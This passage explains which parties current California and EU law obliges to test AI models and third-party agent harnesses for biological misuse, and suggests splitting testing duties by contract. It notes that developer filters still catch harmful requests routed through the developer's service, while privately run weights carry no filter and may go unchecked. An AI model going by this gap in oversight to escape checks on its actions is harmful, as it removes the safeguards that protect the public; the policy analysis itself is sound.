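Current law places most of the duty to test on the model's developer. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers rules including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The largest of these developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. A company that only adds a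 harness to someone else's model does not train one, so this law does not require it to test the result.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The voluntary code of practice calls for testing with tools and software similar to those the providers expect people to use. That should include some agentic testing, but no developer can try every harness its customers might build.

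Under the Act, a company that builds an agent is usually the provider of an AI system, not a model. The strictest duties for systems apply to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and laboratory research is not one of them. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. So neither law clearly requires anyone to test a third-party scientific agent for biological misuse, though ordinary rules on laboratory safety and dangerous materials still apply to the experiments.

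It would make sense for each party to test what it controls. The developer can switch off its filters and measure the model's full ability in a strong harness. The agent's builder can check whether the model still refuses harmful requests in the builder's own harness with the filters on. The laboratory can test whether its equipment blocks prohibited experiments. A contract could assign these duties even where the law does not.

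A developer's filters can still apply to a third-party agent that uses the model through the developer's service. In the comparison by bede.im, Opus 5.5 refused while running in an independent harness called Pi, where the filter still applied because requests went through Anthropic's safeguards. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them privately has no such filter unless they add one, so nobody else may be checking what the agent does.
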